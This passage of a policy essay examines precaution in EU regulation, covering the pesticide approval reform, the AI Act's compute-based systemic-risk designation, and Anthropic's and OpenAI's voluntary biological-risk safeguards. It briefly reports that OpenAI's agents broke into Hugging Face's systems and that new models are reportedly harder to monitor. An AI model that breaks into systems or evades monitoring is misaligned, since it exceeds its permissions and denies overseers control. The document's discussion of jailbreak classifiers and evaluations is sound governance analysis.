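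This fits the Communication better than critics admit. If the timing of reviews should depend on the state of knowledge rather than a fixed schedule, it makes little sense for assessors to re-examine a well-understood, low-risk substance every 15 years while one whose risks are uncertain waits.

#### The critics' legal opinion

The most detailed attack is *The Lawfulness of the Planned Amendments* (Douhaire and Haug-Jurgan, 2026), written by two Berlin lawyers for seven environmental and consumer groups. The lawyers argue that expiry dates prompt a review and also force companies to produce new toxicity data. Without expiry dates, they say, knowledge about a substance would grow mainly through independent research, to which the manufacturer would not have to contribute.

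They add that routine reviews do find problems, and cite two weedkillers, S-metolachlor and flufenacet, whose approvals the Commission refused to renew in 2023 and 2025. The proposal would also stop national authorities from considering new findings about an active substance when they authorise products that contain it. The authorities would have to rely on what was known at the last EU approval, possibly many years earlier.

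The opinion also criticises how the Commission prepared the proposal. The Commission calculated the expected savings and asked selected groups for their views on an abstract description of its plans, but it did not carry out an impact assessment. Douhaire and Haug-Jurgan conclude that it lacked the information needed to judge proportionality, and they have serious doubts about whether the changes are compatible with the precautionary principle in Article 191(2) TFEU.

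Their argument about data is stronger than their argument about legality. A review that depends on new knowledge needs a reliable source of it, and the proposal weakens the main one. Keeping expiry dates for substances with relevant uncertainties solves only part of the problem, because a routine review can also uncover a danger that nobody suspected. The proposal would also shift the burden of proof. Today the company must show at every renewal that its substance is still acceptable. Under the proposal, the approval of a substance that the Commission never selected would stand until somebody raised enough doubt to reopen it.

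A court might still uphold the law. EU judges give lawmakers more discretion than they give anyone else, as in Afton, and have accepted very limited comparisons of costs and benefits. Parliament and the Council could also gather better evidence before adopting the law, which would weaken the complaint about the missing impact assessment.

#### Money, and who can call for a review

In mid-September 2026, 573 researchers, doctors and other experts asked Parliament to pause its work until someone had independently assessed the effects on health, the environment and administration. Økologisk Nu's *573 researchers and experts warn* (2026) reports that they also questioned one of the reasons for unlimited approvals, EFSA's backlog. In a written answer to a national member of parliament, EFSA had said that a modest increase in its resources could speed up the work significantly. If so, more money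 could largely solve the problem that the Commission proposes to solve by changing the law. The proposal is hard to reconcile with the Commission's position in 2000 that tight budgets should not excuse long delays in re-evaluating risks under provisional measures.

The EESC, an EU advisory committee of employers, trade unions and other civil society groups, wants EFSA to have the right to call for a targeted reassessment of any substance with unlimited approval. At present, only the Commission and national governments can do this. The change would be a useful safeguard, though EFSA would still be limited to existing data.

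#### Where the proposal stands

The member states agreed their negotiating position on 30 September 2026, which is much more cautious than the Commission's text. According to The Brussels Times' *EU moves to tighten pesticide rules while easing burden on producers* (2026), the Council would give unlimited approval only to low-risk substances. Other substances would get 15 years at first and 25 years on renewal, with exceptions. The Council would also end systematic renewals for most feed additives, a group that once included virginiamycin.

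Friends of the Earth Europe's *Pesticide omnibus* (2026) calls the Council's version a disaster for health and nature, and points out that farmers could go on using some banned pesticides for up to three years. But the group's comparison with the current limits also shows how far the Council moved from the Commission's position. A 25-year approval is long, but a company still has to produce new data at the end of it.

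Parliament has not yet taken a position. Thin (2026) reports in the critical newsletter *X Marks The Spot* that the two members in charge of the file, Herbert Dorfmann and Michele Picaro, want to go further than the Commission. In *eu opens the door to forever pesticides*, foodwatch, one of the groups that commissioned the legal opinion, likewise describes a draft that would extend unlimited approval to a much larger group of substances.

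Fifty-two learned societies and medical organisations from 16 countries warned about the health risks on 23 November 2026 and called for an independent assessment. The next day, Boursorama's *Pesticides* (2026) reported that Parliament would not vote until 2027. According to Sandin's *Bekämpningsmedel på obestämd tid* (2026), members had struggled to agree on a compromise. Talks with the Council cannot begin until Parliament has a position, so the Council presidency will miss its target of a deal by the end of 2026. The limits of 10 and 15 years still apply until the institutions agree.

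### How often precaution turns out to be a false alarm

These disputes reflect a worry that precaution burdens many products that later prove harmless. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tested this in a chapter of *Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2013 European Environment Agency report. They searched the literature for claims that a government had regulated a risk that turned out not to exist, found 88, and checked each against the scientific evidence and the regulatory history.

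Only four, or about 5%, proved to be false alarms. In most of the others, the risk was real, scientists still disagreed about it, or no government had regulated it. In some cases, avoiding one risk had created another.

The four genuine cases were the American response to swine flu in 1976, the restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, the restrictions on food irradiation, and the response to southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease. The harm was mostly economic, except in the swine flu case. The United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and some of them developed a paralysing nerve disorder afterwards. The saccharin case is an example of a review that worked, though slowly. The United States required a warning label in 1977 because saccharin caused bladder tumours in rats, and dropped it in 2000 after researchers found that the tumours arose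 in a way that does not apply to people.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them is a poor reason to avoid precaution, but their numbers support only the narrower claim that critics of regulation have often chosen bad examples. The 88 cases were the ones critics had complained about, not a random sample of precautionary measures, so 5% is not the rate at which such measures prove unnecessary. Many of the examples were also American, and few of those measures had to meet conditions like the EU's.

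The definition of a false alarm leaves out other mistakes, such as a ban that was far too strict for a small but real risk. It also leaves out measures against risks that scientists still dispute. This matters most for provisional measures, because they are meant to last only as long as the dispute does. The EU's ban on the five hormones could be entirely unnecessary and still not count as a false alarm, because nobody has done the research that would show this.

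## How the EU AI Act designates models with systemic risk

The EU's AI Act puts a general-purpose model in its stricter category mainly because of how much computing power the developer used to train it, and nobody has to show first that the model is dangerous. Lawmakers adopted the Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026 with a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Osborne Clarke, the amendments did not change which models belong in the category or their developers' duties.

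The Act has a category for models with systemic risk, which it defines as a risk that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread widely through the products built on them. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm, including harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025) points out, though, that in practice the Act sorts general-purpose models by their capabilities rather than by the risk they pose.

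### What training compute shows

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, part of its online edition of the Act, a model can enter the category in two ways. It may have "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced general-purpose models. Or the Commission may decide that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. (A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers.)

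A common way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. With 120 billion parameters, it needs about 1.1 × 10^25 and crosses the threshold. The total also includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data, so the smaller model could cross it too.

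A model does not become dangerous at exactly 20 billion parameters. *Recital 111*, the lawmakers' explanation published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". The lawmakers wanted the Commission to adjust the threshold as technology changes and to supplement it with benchmarks.

Compute is therefore a screening signal. It is useful because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, whereas test results come later and experts disagree about them. But a developer may use a lot of compute to train a mediocre model, while a rival with better methods builds a stronger one with less. The count also leaves out the compute a model uses after release, although some models do much better when they have longer to work on a question.

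A compute figure alone would probably not meet the standard in *Artegodan*, because it raises no specific doubt about that model. A designation based on compute, like the ban on bacitracin zinc, relies on what is known about similar cases. Such knowledge is a good reason to require tests of a model, but not to take it off the market.

The compute threshold treats all developers alike, wherever they are based, but two equally capable models can fall on opposite sides of it. The Act reduces this problem by letting the Commission individually designate the model below the threshold. A developer must also notify the Commission of any model with high-impact capabilities, even one below the threshold. But Article 51 doesn't specify a benchmark for identifying these capabilities, so this duty is much harder to enforce than the one based on compute.

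### Notifying the Commission and arguing back

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of learning that it will. The provider is the company that puts the model on the market under its own name. Companies usually know before training ends that a model will meet the condition, because they have to plan large training runs and reserve computing power in advance, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 112* explains. Early notice matters most for open-source models, because safeguards are harder to add once anyone can download the model.

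The provider may argue in its notification that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, but it must substantiate this. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it must reject them, and the model remains classified as a model with systemic risk.

The burden of proof is on the provider, as it is for the maker of a new pesticide. But the provider can release its model without meeting that burden, and has to meet it only to avoid the extra duties. This makes the reversed burden much easier to justify.

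A provider that notifies during training, however, cannot yet test the finished model, so it has to argue from the model's design or from forecasts of its capabilities. A company training a very large model only to predict the weather might manage this, if the Act counted such a model as general-purpose, but the developer of an ordinary chatbot would have few arguments to make. Article 52 does not expressly provide for a second attempt once the provider has test results.

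### Designation by decision

The Commission can also designate a model itself, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, the first four of which appear in Prighter's *Annex XIII*. There are seven in all:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
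- the training compute, or related figures such as the cost, duration or energy use of training
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- its results on benchmarks and evaluations, including how autonomous it is and which tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users.

Most of these criteria measure the size of the model or its audience. Only the fifth directly concerns what the model can do, and none covers whether the model has helped anyone cause harm. The annex does not weight the criteria, so the Commission could designate a model with modest training compute and very strong test results, or one with millions of users and unremarkable results.

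A report by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, suggests that the number of people using a model could be a key indicator of systemic risk, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. The number of users is a reasonable measure of exposure, the third step of a risk assessment, when the feared harm is something like a chatbot misleading many people slightly, but it is a poor measure of the danger that someone will build a weapon, because one user is enough.

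Under Annex XIII, an official who suspects that a model could help someone make a biological weapon only has to show that the model is about as capable, or has as much impact, as the most advanced ones. This is usually much easier than proving the suspicion, but it also means that outsiders can learn little from a designation about which danger, if any, concerned the Commission.

### What a provider must then do

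Article 55 of the Act adds four duties. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including by deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses. It must also assess and mitigate possible systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattacks. An open-source developer also loses its exemption from some documentation duties that apply to other general-purpose models.

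Providers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a company runs quick, often automated evaluations at set points, such as after using a certain amount of computation or giving more people access. It expands the assessment if those evaluations, an incident or monitoring after release gives it reason to. Before release, it must always complete a full cycle of identifying risks, analysing them, deciding whether they are acceptable and reducing them if they are not.

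The code also requires a company to repeat the full assessment if its reasons for considering the risk acceptable no longer hold, or if the way people use the model changes substantially. The company must also review its whole safety framework at least once a year after release, and sooner after a serious incident. It may have as little as two days to report incidents that affect critical infrastructure.

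A model is therefore either in the category or not, but its provider's duties can vary, because a provider whose tests find little danger has little to mitigate. This probably makes the compute threshold proportionate despite its crudeness, since the developer of a wrongly included model mostly has to do some testing, paperwork and security work. The Act is also consistent with how the EU treats better understood dangers, in that it is no stricter with AI models than the EU is with pesticides or medicines, which need official approval before companies can sell them.

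The code departs from the Communication on who decides how much risk is acceptable. Each company defines its own risk tiers and acceptance criteria and explains them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The company must add safety margins for abilities that its tests may have missed and for safeguards that users may get around. The AI Office can object, but the company first proposes the level of protection, which political authorities should choose under the Communication. Two companies could follow the code and still accept different levels of risk from similar models.

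Lawmakers' own comparison of costs is harder to find. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, so the analysis behind it could not have covered these duties. Parliament and the Council added the chapter during the negotiations. After *Afton Chemical*, a court would be unlikely to strike the chapter down because that analysis left the duties out, but the EU may not have calculated the costs and benefits of the 10^25 threshold before adopting it.

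### How much testing is proportionate

Even a duty to test can be disproportionate, because good evaluations are expensive and may disrupt a developer's work. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., 2026) sets out how the Commission could decide how much evaluation to require. The paper grew out of workshops held by the AI Office. Its two lead authors work there and two others work at the Joint Research Centre, though they wrote in a personal capacity.

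The three parts of the proportionality test can be applied to each evaluation. To be suitable, an evaluation has to give regulators enough information about the risk in question. It should resemble real conditions, detect meaningful differences between models, measure abilities that matter to a specific route to harm, and follow sound measurement practice. A quiz can't detect meaningful differences if every new model passes it easily or if no model can begin to answer it.

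An evaluation is necessary if no other gives at least as much information at a lower burden. The burden includes money, computing power, staff time and intrusiveness, such as access to sensitive parts of the model. Suppose one test costs €50,000 and another costs €200,000. If they are equally informative, the regulator can require only the cheaper one. If the expensive test reveals more, both are necessary in this sense, and the regulator has to decide whether the extra information is worth €150,000. In this balancing step, the regulator also weighs the model's likely danger and the provider's size.

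Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with cheap tests and moving to harder ones only if the results are inconclusive, too easy to achieve or worrying. They illustrate this with three ways of testing whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software:

- HonestCyberEval shows the model the section of code where researchers have planted a flaw. It is cheap to run. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in reality, but success is only weak evidence of danger.
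- BountyBench comes closer to the conditions in which security experts work and covers more stages of an attack. It takes more effort to set up.
- CyberGym tests the model on a larger and more varied set of flaws, which makes the results more reliable. It appears to be the most expensive of the three.

This is the most useful attempt so far to turn the Communication's principles into instructions for AI, because it ties the burden on a company to the evidence. It also offers a sensible way to show that a model lacks a capability, since failing an easy version of a task, even with hints, is much stronger evidence of this than failing a hard version. That inference still depends on the testers having got the model to perform as well as it can.

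However, the first step may screen out few of the models that matter most. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a system that can do that will rarely fail a test in which it is told where to look. For the most advanced models, regulators would then usually be choosing between the expensive tests, and the method helps least with that choice. The authors concede that nobody yet has a good way to measure how informative an evaluation is or to weigh that against its burden.

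They also use precaution mainly as a reason to keep testing until the evaluators are confident enough in their estimate. An ordered series of tests does not resolve the harder question in the Communication of what to do in the meantime. The Commission would still have to decide whether a released model should stay available, perhaps with extra safeguards, while the slower tests run.

### How a model leaves the category

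A designation has no expiry date. Under Article 52, a provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment, but not until six months after the decision. The request must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must take the request into account but does not have to reassess the model. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again.

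Six months is a long wait for AI developers, who may have replaced the model by then, though pesticide producers wait years. The waiting period protects the Commission from constant requests, but it would be easier to defend with an exception for decisive new evidence, such as a well-run experiment completed in the second month.

The requirement for new reasons resembles the rule in *Artegodan* that the Commission could not withdraw a medicine without new data, but here it restricts the company. The company probably cannot succeed just by presenting its original arguments better, though a court might accept a new analysis of old test results as a new reason.

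The right to request reassessment covers models that the Commission has designated under Article 52(4), which refers to Annex XIII. The provision does not mention models classified through the compute presumption, including those whose providers tried and failed to rebut it. Those providers could presumably challenge the rejection in the General Court or send the Commission new evidence, but Article 52 does not oblige the Commission to respond. This gap is hard to justify because the presumption rests on weaker evidence than an individual decision should.

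Article 52 also does not require the Commission to review a designation on its own initiative, whereas trade law requires countries that adopt provisional food measures to review them. The Act does better at producing evidence, because a provider must keep evaluating its model for as long as the model is classified as having systemic risk, and so cannot avoid a test just because it fears the result.

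A model could also lose its systemic-risk classification for reasons unrelated to its safety. The Act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. If the Commission raised the compute threshold to 10^26, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would no longer be presumed to have high-impact capabilities, although it would be just as useful to an attacker. The definition of those capabilities has the same weakness, because it compares each model with the best available. The comparison makes sense if newer models create most of the additional danger. But under the Communication, the arrival of something more powerful is not in itself a reason to end a measure. The Commission could address this by designating the older model individually.

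### Inspections, recalls and fines

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Providers of models released before the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, lists the powers the Commission gained on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine a company just for refusing a request for information.

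The Act requires stronger evidence for some of these powers than for designation. As adopted in 2024, Article 93 lets the Commission request risk mitigation measures if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. That is close to the standard of reasonable doubt in *Artegodan*. The same article lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate", which leaves the courts to set most of the limits. Judges also have more control over fines than over designations, because they can cancel, reduce or increase a fine and are not limited to checking for a manifest error.

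On 11 September 2026, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said publicly that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By late November, the Commission had taken the much milder step of asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

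Asking questions first is proportionate, and the Commission may have little choice. Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked EU leaders for full enforcement. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to check claims about training compute and test results. They are right that this is a weakness, because a presumption based on compute is only as reliable as the figure the company reports.

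No court has settled whether the Act covers a model that its developer has not released. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But Article 55 requires providers to address risks that may stem from a model's "development", and the duty to notify can begin before training ends. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the law. That is sensible advice, since a model that never goes on sale can still attack other people's computers during a test.

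As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any individual designation, and no provider's rebuttal, request for reassessment or court challenge appears to be public. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. If a provider successfully rebutted the presumption, its model would not be on the list, so outsiders might never learn which arguments had worked. The Commission could fix this by publishing a short summary of its reasons that leaves out trade secrets.

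### Whether the precautionary principle applies

The provisions on designation do not mention the precautionary principle. Articles 51, 52 and 55 and the two recitals that explain the procedure refer only to capabilities and systemic risks. It is therefore debatable whether the principle has any legal role in designation, especially since it developed in disputes about health and the environment.

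Mougan and colleagues have no doubt that the precautionary principle applies here. They call precaution a binding administrative principle of EU law, cite the Communication, and note that the recitals of the Code of Practice refer to both precaution and proportionality. The case law gives their view considerable support, since the General Court has extended the principle to public safety. The AI Act also aims at a high level of protection for health and safety, and a model that might help someone spread a disease clearly raises both concerns.

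But systemic risk also includes harm to fundamental rights and to society. There is no dose-response curve for lost privacy or a damaged election, and the four steps of risk assessment were not designed for such harms. To apply the principle to them, a court would have to extend it further than it has in the cases on food, fuel and pesticides. The Act is also partly meant to make the EU's internal market work, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) states that the 2026 amendments are based on the treaty article for that purpose. This objection is weaker, because an internal market law can still protect health.

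The Act can also be read in terms of risk and proportionality. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers) examines how guidelines, delegated acts, codes of practice and technical standards could make the Act more risk-based. On this view, the priority is to match the rules to the actual risk, and a fixed compute threshold is an obvious thing to improve. The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because the Communication also requires a risk assessment and a proportionate response. It differs mainly in what it allows an authority to do when it cannot finish the assessment.

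The dispute has little effect on designation. Lawmakers have already decided that high capability is enough, so the Commission does not need the precautionary principle to designate a model. After *Fidenato*, it also could not use the principle to designate a model that does not meet the statutory criteria.

The precautionary principle matters more when the Commission wants to restrict or recall a model on incomplete evidence. It would let the Commission act before its evaluation was conclusive, but it would also let the provider demand to see a comparison between acting and not acting, which the Commission had omitted for fipronil.

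## Precautionary designations by AI companies

Before the AI Act's duties took effect in August 2025, two American companies placed their own models in a stricter category without proof that the models were dangerous. Anthropic did so in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI did so in July with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on the internet. Each company suspected that its model could help someone with little training make a biological weapon.

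### When tests stop being reassuring

A company's safety framework sets a dangerous ability as a threshold, and testers use harmless stand-in tasks to check whether each new model has reached it. Once models pass the easy tasks, the results become ambiguous, so the company needs a rule about which safeguards apply until it is clear whether a model has reached the threshold.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had such a rule in 2025. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and Anthropic had released all its earlier models under ASL-2. Anthropic explained that a model needed the next level if it had reached the threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. Suppose testers think a score of 80% on a set of laboratory problems would mean real danger, and that only a score under 50% is reassuring. A model that scores 65% would get the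 stricter safeguards, although nobody has shown that it is dangerous.

The burden of proof is on whoever wants lighter safeguards, as it is on the applicant for a new pesticide, but Anthropic had to persuade only itself, not a regulator.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company applied its ASL-3 threshold, which was the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific or technical education in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the threshold not to need the ASL-3 safeguards, but it had improved on tasks that stand in for making biological weapons. Anthropic therefore decided to give its next, most advanced model those safeguards even if it had not established that the model needed them. It wanted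 the safeguards ready before they became necessary, and it expected to improve them through use.

Opus 4 then did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of the stand-in tasks, including some about acquiring viruses. Experts who tried to get dangerous help from it saw more worrying behaviour, and some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic developed alongside it, improved less and did not come near the threshold.

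None of this established how much closer a science graduate could get to a working weapon. Making one takes a lot of knowledge and skill, people usually get stuck at some steps, and attempts often fail. Anthropic did rule out the need for ASL-4, the next level up.

The experts Anthropic consulted thought that a model would be most dangerous if it helped someone through a long project over many exchanges. The company therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably get around a model's protections. It did not try to block single, widely available facts, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin. The main defence was a set of classifiers, separate language models that scan requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of harmful content. Anthropic also checked conversations afterwards and paid outsiders to report jailbreaks. Vetted organisations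 could get exemptions from some of the blocking.

More than 100 new security controls protected the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A thief who copied the weights could run Opus 4 without any classifiers. One control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the weights took up 2 terabytes and the limit were 1 megabyte per second, copying them would take about 23 days, which would give Anthropic time to notice. Anthropic did not design the controls to stop hackers working for a state, or employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights.

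Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers would sometimes block legitimate requests, and said they added a "moderate" amount of computing. It gave no figure for either effect in its report, though it did state that 5.2% of employees worked on security or closely related tasks.

The classifiers initially covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. That was reasonable if the worrying results were mainly about biology, but the report does not give this as the reason.

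Anthropic promised in its announcement to keep testing Opus 4, and said it might remove or adjust the ASL-3 safeguards if it concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. Its policy was stricter and required a model to be far enough below the threshold, so a model just under it would meet only the announcement's condition. Anthropic set no date for finishing the tests.

### ChatGPT agent

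OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT agent system card* that it would treat the product as having High capability in biology and chemistry, a category in its own safety framework. A model meets the threshold if it can meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this, and called its decision precautionary. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, quoted in *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, said this was the first model the company had classified as High for biological risk.

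The test results don't explain why OpenAI started with this model. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, an outside analysis of the system card, found that the agent performed about as well on OpenAI's tests as earlier models such as o3, which the company had not classified as High. One possible explanation is that the agent could do more with the same knowledge. NTI's *Risky Business*, an assessment by a biosecurity organisation, describes how the agent can navigate websites, carry out multi-step research, run code and analyse data. Another is that OpenAI had become less willing to accept the same risk. Several governments changed their tolerance of risk in this way with the fungicide fenarimol. A company may do so too, but it should say so, because otherwise outsiders will assume that the new model is more dangerous than the old one.

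OpenAI trained the agent to refuse requests that might help someone make a biological weapon. Fortune (2025) reported that classifiers and monitors ran constantly and that the company sent suspicious requests to experts for review. One OpenAI researcher said publicly that releasing the model without such measures would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though nobody could be sure it was dangerous. The measures probably burden biologists and students most, since many questions about pathogens have both peaceful and harmful uses.

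Outsiders could not tell how well OpenAI had protected the weights. *ChatGPT Agent* notes that the company did not say whether it had met its framework's security standard for High models, and that the standard is too vague for outsiders to disprove a claim that it had.

OpenAI's reasoning implies that good evidence of how much novices gain from the model should settle whether to treat it as High. OpenAI still lacked definitive evidence when it released GPT-5 the following month, and it explained its decision to treat the reasoning version as High in almost the same words.

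### What became of the two designations

As of December 2026, Anthropic does not appear to have announced whether Opus 4 crossed the threshold. Newer models have made the question much less important. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers later models, including Mythos 5.

The classifiers stayed in use after the uncertainty about Opus 4 had ended. According to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic ran bug bounties, which reward people for finding flaws, on its biological weapons classifiers from April to September 2026. It used the bounties as a benchmark for a new automated system that searches for jailbreaks. In September, Anthropic also reported blocking several accounts whose use of its models could have supported biological weapons development (McPhillips, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*). This supports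 the decision to watch for misuse, but it does not show that Opus 4 could have given those users much help.

Anthropic has changed its framework more than its safeguards. In February 2026 it published version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, citing what it had learned about the old version's benefits and shortcomings (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, puts the safety levels in an appendix of notes. The main text contains recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals, and rules for published risk reports, including external review.

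Anthropic now relies more on written arguments about risk and less on a rule that triggers safeguards automatically. Written arguments can include details that a simple threshold leaves out. But the old rule required stricter safeguards unless Anthropic had shown that a model was far enough below the threshold, and anyone could ask whether it had. It is harder to tell when a company has broken a promise to weigh risks carefully.

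*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, welcomes the greater transparency but points out that the new documents still rely largely on what the company says about itself. GovAI would rather have a company admit its constraints than retain commitments it won't follow. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. These concerns seem fair, and the last matters most for precaution, because a company can drop a voluntary rule just when applying it becomes expensive.

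### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a law to slow AI development and described what the company was already doing voluntarily (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Three of the measures end in different ways:

- Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models, its most advanced ones, until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse.
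- It has delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It will extend the delay if its progress on safety and security is not good enough.
- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. This is an experiment.

The release pause depends on the classifiers reaching a required standard. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that they were not yet at the standard more capable models require. In the Communication's terms, the pause ends when someone has found a way to reduce the risk, even if its exact size is still unknown. This condition would be easier to check if Anthropic published the standard, such as the share of serious attacks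 that the classifiers must stop.

The 14-day wait ends on the fifteenth day whether or not testing is complete. Safety and security teams may use the model during the wait, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), so they might discover a problem in that time. A longer wait would still not depend on the testing being finished. Anthropic could fix this by promising to wait 14 days or until certain tests are complete, whichever is later.

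The pretraining delay combines a minimum period with a condition. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic wanted time to secure its model weights and improve alignment (how reliably a model acts as its developers intend). No security incident prompted the delay, so it is precautionary in the everyday sense, but Anthropic has not said which scientific uncertainty the extra weeks are meant to resolve.

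### Measured against the EU conditions

The EU conditions apply to these companies only by analogy, but the 2025 safeguards were probably proportionate under them. Both companies kept their products on sale and restricted only a narrow range of help, and Anthropic's exemptions for vetted users made its restrictions milder. The Court of Justice upheld the European cap on the fuel additive MMT, which hurt the additive's producer far more than these safeguards hurt the two companies. The 2026 release pause is much more severe because it keeps a product from most customers, so it needs a better explanation than "not yet at the standard".

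It is harder to judge whether the safeguards go far enough, because neither company has said how much risk it will accept. If a model raised a novice's chance of making a weapon from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the chance would be ten times higher but still small. Words like "significantly" and "meaningfully" are too vague to determine whether such a model is over the threshold.

Anthropic's 2025 rule was consistent in that a model got the same ASL-3 safeguards whether it had reached the threshold or the company merely could not show that it was far enough below. Ignorance alone therefore did not lead to harsher treatment. But confirming the danger would have changed nothing for users, and Anthropic had little practical reason to finish the tests once the safeguards were running. OpenAI's record is less consistent, unless the company had a good reason for treating ChatGPT agent differently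 from o3. The two companies' thresholds also differ. Anthropic's refers to people with a basic technical education and OpenAI's to novices, so a model that helps only trained people could cross Anthropic's threshold and stay below OpenAI's.

Anthropic's report is weakest in comparing action with inaction. Anthropic described the danger and listed some drawbacks of its safeguards, but did not weigh one against the other. The General Court accepted a few paragraphs of background in the neonicotinoid case, so the report might meet the formal requirement. But it doesn't help a reader decide whether the classifiers block too many harmless questions for the protection they give.

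Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how much the newer measures would delay dangerous AI (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). In his model, if Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout the period when AI increasingly does AI research, the wait would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates this. The six-week delay has less effect because it happens once and other research continues, whereas the 14-day wait applies to every new frontier model.

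These figures depend on uncertain assumptions about how AI will develop, and they measure only lost time, not what Anthropic would gain by using the six weeks to make its weights harder to steal. But they are specific enough to dispute. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls 14 days hopelessly inadequate. It optimistically assumes that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI starts improving itself quickly, and even then the waits would total only 84 days. The actual delay would probably be shorter, since a company can keep doing research with its older models while it waits.

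Review is also weak. Anthropic said what might lead it to relax the safeguards on Opus 4, but more than 18 months later it does not appear to have published a conclusion on whether to do so. This resembles Japan's failure in the fruit dispute, though testing an AI model for dangerous abilities is much harder than comparing varieties of fruit, and Anthropic did keep working on its safeguards. Still, a short notice that it had settled the question or given up on it would have taken Anthropic very little effort.

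### The case for letting companies decide

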